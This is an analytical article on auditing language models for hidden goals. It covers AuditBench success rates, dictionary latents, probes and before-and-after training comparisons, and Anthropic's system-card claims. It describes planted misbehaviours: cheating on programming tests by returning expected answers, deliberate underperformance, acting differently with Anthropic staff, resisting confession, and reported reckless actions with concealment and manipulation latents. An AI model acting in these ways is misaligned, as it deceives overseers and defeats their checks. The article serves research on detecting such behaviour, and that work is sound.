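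The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote a large batch of prompts and collected responses from the model under investigation. The most successful tool gave that model fragments of plain text to continue, without the usual chat format.

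The dictionary tool provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. It worked as follows:

1. Run the target on 50 fixed, general-purpose prompts and record the activations at layer 50.
2. Find the 50 latents that fire most strongly on each token, using a public dictionary for the original Llama model.
3. Have a language model discard latents that it judges to be about grammar or other low-level patterns.
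4. Discard tokens whose remaining latents don't share a theme, and show the agent the labels of the rest.

Evidence could be lost at each step. The agent couldn't choose the prompts, and a model that behaves differently only with Anthropic researchers might show nothing unusual on general prompts. That may be why no tool that used the model's internals, including the dictionary, helped with this behaviour. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation. It exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the four versions, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

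The dictionary was much more useful in one case, a model trained on documents that made it sceptical of AI regulation. The dictionary's latents included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked the model about policy. The last column of the table repeats the previous section's calculation of the probability that a model has the behaviour after one failed attempt to find it, assuming an initial probability of 10% and no false alarms.

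| Tool added to chat | Successful attempts out of 16 | Probability after a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.4% |
| Dictionary | 8 | 5.3% |
| Activation oracle | 14 | 1.4% |
| Batch of replies with chosen openings | 15 | 0.7% |
| Batch of plain-text continuations | 15 | 0.7% |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Failed attempts were more informative with the dictionary than with chat alone, but the other tools made them more informative still.

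The assumption of no false alarms is generous. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent must always make ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Agents sometimes miss a planted behaviour even when their tools show them a directly relevant latent. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The dictionary tool showed the agents a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have connected the latent to the cheating.

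Results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did worse with the same tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. The 2025 auditing game inspired the document method, so the game's target was probably one of the easier kinds.

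Sheshadri and colleagues cite a separate auditing game in which tools that only question a model were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity.

A failed search of this kind shows that a particular agent, with particular tools and prompts, did not find a problem. Readers can compare that result with how often the agent finds planted behaviours. For the hardest type of model in AuditBench, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across tools. At that rate, a failed search would lower a 10% estimated chance of a problem only to about 8%, even if the agent never raised false alarms.

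### How developers word the absence of a problem

When developers assess a model for release, nobody has planted a behaviour for them to find, so they have no known answer to check their findings against. Anthropic says that one of the two major challenges in auditing is ruling out problems that the audit has missed. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe how it uses evidence from a model's internals.

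An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and a judge scored each transcript for states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means the state is "absent from the readouts". Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but has no visible connection to what the model does. A score of 6 or more requires a link to a specific choice. The scale therefore partly distinguishes states the model only represents from states it acts on.

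Awareness of being tested scored 6 or higher in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that criticises the card for saying little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The other 57% of transcripts include scores from 1 to 5, so they can't all be counted as showing no awareness. Even a score of 1 reflects only what the tools displayed for that transcript.

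In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the assessed risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the broadest claim, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". None of them requires a complete list of the model's features.

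The word "pervasive" limits the claim. The *Risk Report* argues that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm, which doesn't mean it is unlikely. The report also lists a limitation: some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A goal activated only by a rare trigger would fall into this category.

Searches inside models have often helped explain behaviour that developers had already noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability analysis indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The behaviour alone would not have distinguished this from a careless mistake. Researchers also looked for unspoken awareness of being graded, negative reactions and reasons for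 stopping tasks early, but they had to name each of these in advance.

Anthropic made prominent use of dictionary latents in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It monitored internal activity on a large scale during training and studied features for "transgressive action". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the methods, the dictionary came from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, at one stage of its later training. Its labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

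*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, reports that latents for concealment and manipulation were active while the model carried out transgressive actions. It also quotes Anthropic's conclusion that reckless and deceptive behaviours in the final version "do not appear to be completely absent". If these latents had been inactive, that result would have applied only to one layer of one version of the model, on the transcripts that researchers examined.

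In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called dictionary latents and related methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This describes their use better than the older hope of listing every feature, since they provide evidence about particular episodes, while the overall judgement of a model depends on much other evidence too.

### Comparing a model before and after training

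Developers usually keep copies of a model from earlier in its training, so they can compare copies to see what a stage of training changed. This is a smaller question than what the whole model contains. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 5 System Card* describes a comparison of this kind in the 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that Julian Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison doesn't require a dictionary of features, because the researcher examines the difference between the two sets of activations directly.

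Gaps in a dictionary, usually a worry, can also provide evidence, since a newly learned concept may appear in the part of a model's activations that the dictionary can't reconstruct. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses a reference dictionary, adjusted to fit the model under study, and subtracts its reconstruction from the model's activations. It then trains a second autoencoder on what remains and ranks the new latents by how much more strongly they respond to the suspected objective than to a control.

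The tests covered two models, Mistral and Qwen, and three planted objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In the dessert test, the method found latents that fired on phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". The Mistral tests also included an ordinary autoencoder trained for each target, whose first relevant latent ranked 12th, and a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together, whose first relevant latent ranked 9th. Reading the top 20 latents from either would have revealed the objective, so the main advantage of the reference dictionary may be that it avoids training a full dictionary for every model.

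The test was easier than a real audit. The transcripts showed the planted objective in action, so the searchers didn't have to guess what would trigger it. An existing dictionary is also unlikely to have a latent for an invented dessert. If a model instead learned a goal made of familiar concepts, such as pleasing its graders, the reference dictionary might reconstruct most of the relevant activity and leave little for the second autoencoder to capture.

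When a comparison of a model before and after a stage of training finds nothing, it shows only that the stage made no recognisable change of the kind in question on the tested inputs. A goal the model already had when the stage began would be present both before and after, so the comparison would not reveal it. A null result is also weaker evidence when the stage was long and varied, because a change that matters could be one among thousands.

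### Searching several dictionaries

Researchers can also search dictionaries of several widths, trained from different seeds, in case one dictionary lacks a latent for the goal. AuditBench used only one public dictionary, so its results don't show how much this would help. Researchers could make a rough estimate from the earlier experiment with 96 seeds, in which most latents reappeared either in nearly all runs or in hardly any.

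If a goal's latent appears in nearly every run, a second dictionary is hardly needed. If it appears in only 5% of runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten dictionaries contains it (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and raising that chance to 95% would take 59 dictionaries. Changing the width can also help, because a general latent may fail to activate on many cases at one width but activate on them at another, as happened with words starting with "a".

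More dictionaries also mean more latents to read and more false leads. In AuditBench, a different tool produced damaging false leads when steering models towards honesty made them admit to misalignment they didn't have. Agents pursued these confessions, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

If the search finds nothing, researchers can say that no one recognised a latent for the goal in dictionaries of the stated widths and seeds, trained on the stated text. This claim is broader than one about a single dictionary, but it doesn't cover a goal whose latent is absorbed in the same contexts in every dictionary, or a goal that never became active in the text.

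### Probes for known concepts and dictionaries for unknown ones

If researchers can name a worrying concept and collect examples of it, they can train a probe to detect it. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries could produce probes that worked better on text unlike their training examples. The results contributed to the team's decision in 2025 to stop focusing its research on dictionaries. Nanda said simple baselines such as linear probes had worked better than dictionaries, though some outside projects had found uses for them.

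Labelled probes also beat the best dictionaries on the artificial data of SynthSAEBench. This is unsurprising, because researchers train a probe on the concept they want to detect, while dictionary training encourages absorption. For example, the probe for words starting with S correctly classified "short", but the S latent did not activate on it. A probe can also use information in the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

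Latents can be unreliable detectors in other ways. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments on Llama 3.1, using public dictionaries. They reproduced the basic results but found it hard to distinguish latents on similar themes. The effects of steering also varied with layer, strength and context. They concluded that current methods are often too unreliable for safety-critical uses.

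Probes have another advantage for absence claims: researchers can measure a probe's recall on labelled examples it hasn't seen. Suppose a probe detects 95% of them, and there is a 10% chance that a given transcript contains the concept. If the probe doesn't respond, and false alarms are too rare to matter, that chance falls to about 0.6%. This shows only that the concept, as the labelled examples define it, is probably absent from that transcript. A probe trained on lies told in a game might miss strategic deception, in which case the 95% figure wouldn't apply. In 2025, Nanda put the chance that the simplest possible probe would work for monitoring dangerous models at 60%.

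A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought of. Dictionaries are more useful for this because their training needs no labels, so they can reveal distinctions such as the one between base64 that encodes readable text and base64 that doesn't. Discovery also requires less recall than ruling a concept out, which takes a latent that fires every time the concept is present. A latent can suggest a hypothesis by firing just once where someone is looking, and researchers can then test the hypothesis in other ways.

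Nanda still finds dictionaries useful when researchers are confused about a model and need ideas. Nanda also cited work that used dictionaries to generate hypotheses about social-science data and got the best results at the time on the field's benchmarks. In the auditing game, too, interpretability tools helped agents form hypotheses that they could then check.

AuditBench is the main evidence against this argument, because identifying an unknown behaviour is a discovery task and the dictionary tool seldom helped. But the tool showed only latents active on 50 fixed prompts, and the agents sometimes ignored a good lead. A fairer test would let the investigator choose the prompts and compare investigators of different ability using the same dictionary.

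Until someone runs such a test, an unsuccessful discovery search shows only that a particular investigator saw nothing suspicious among the latents active on particular inputs. The investigators missed the programming cheat even though its latent was shown to them.
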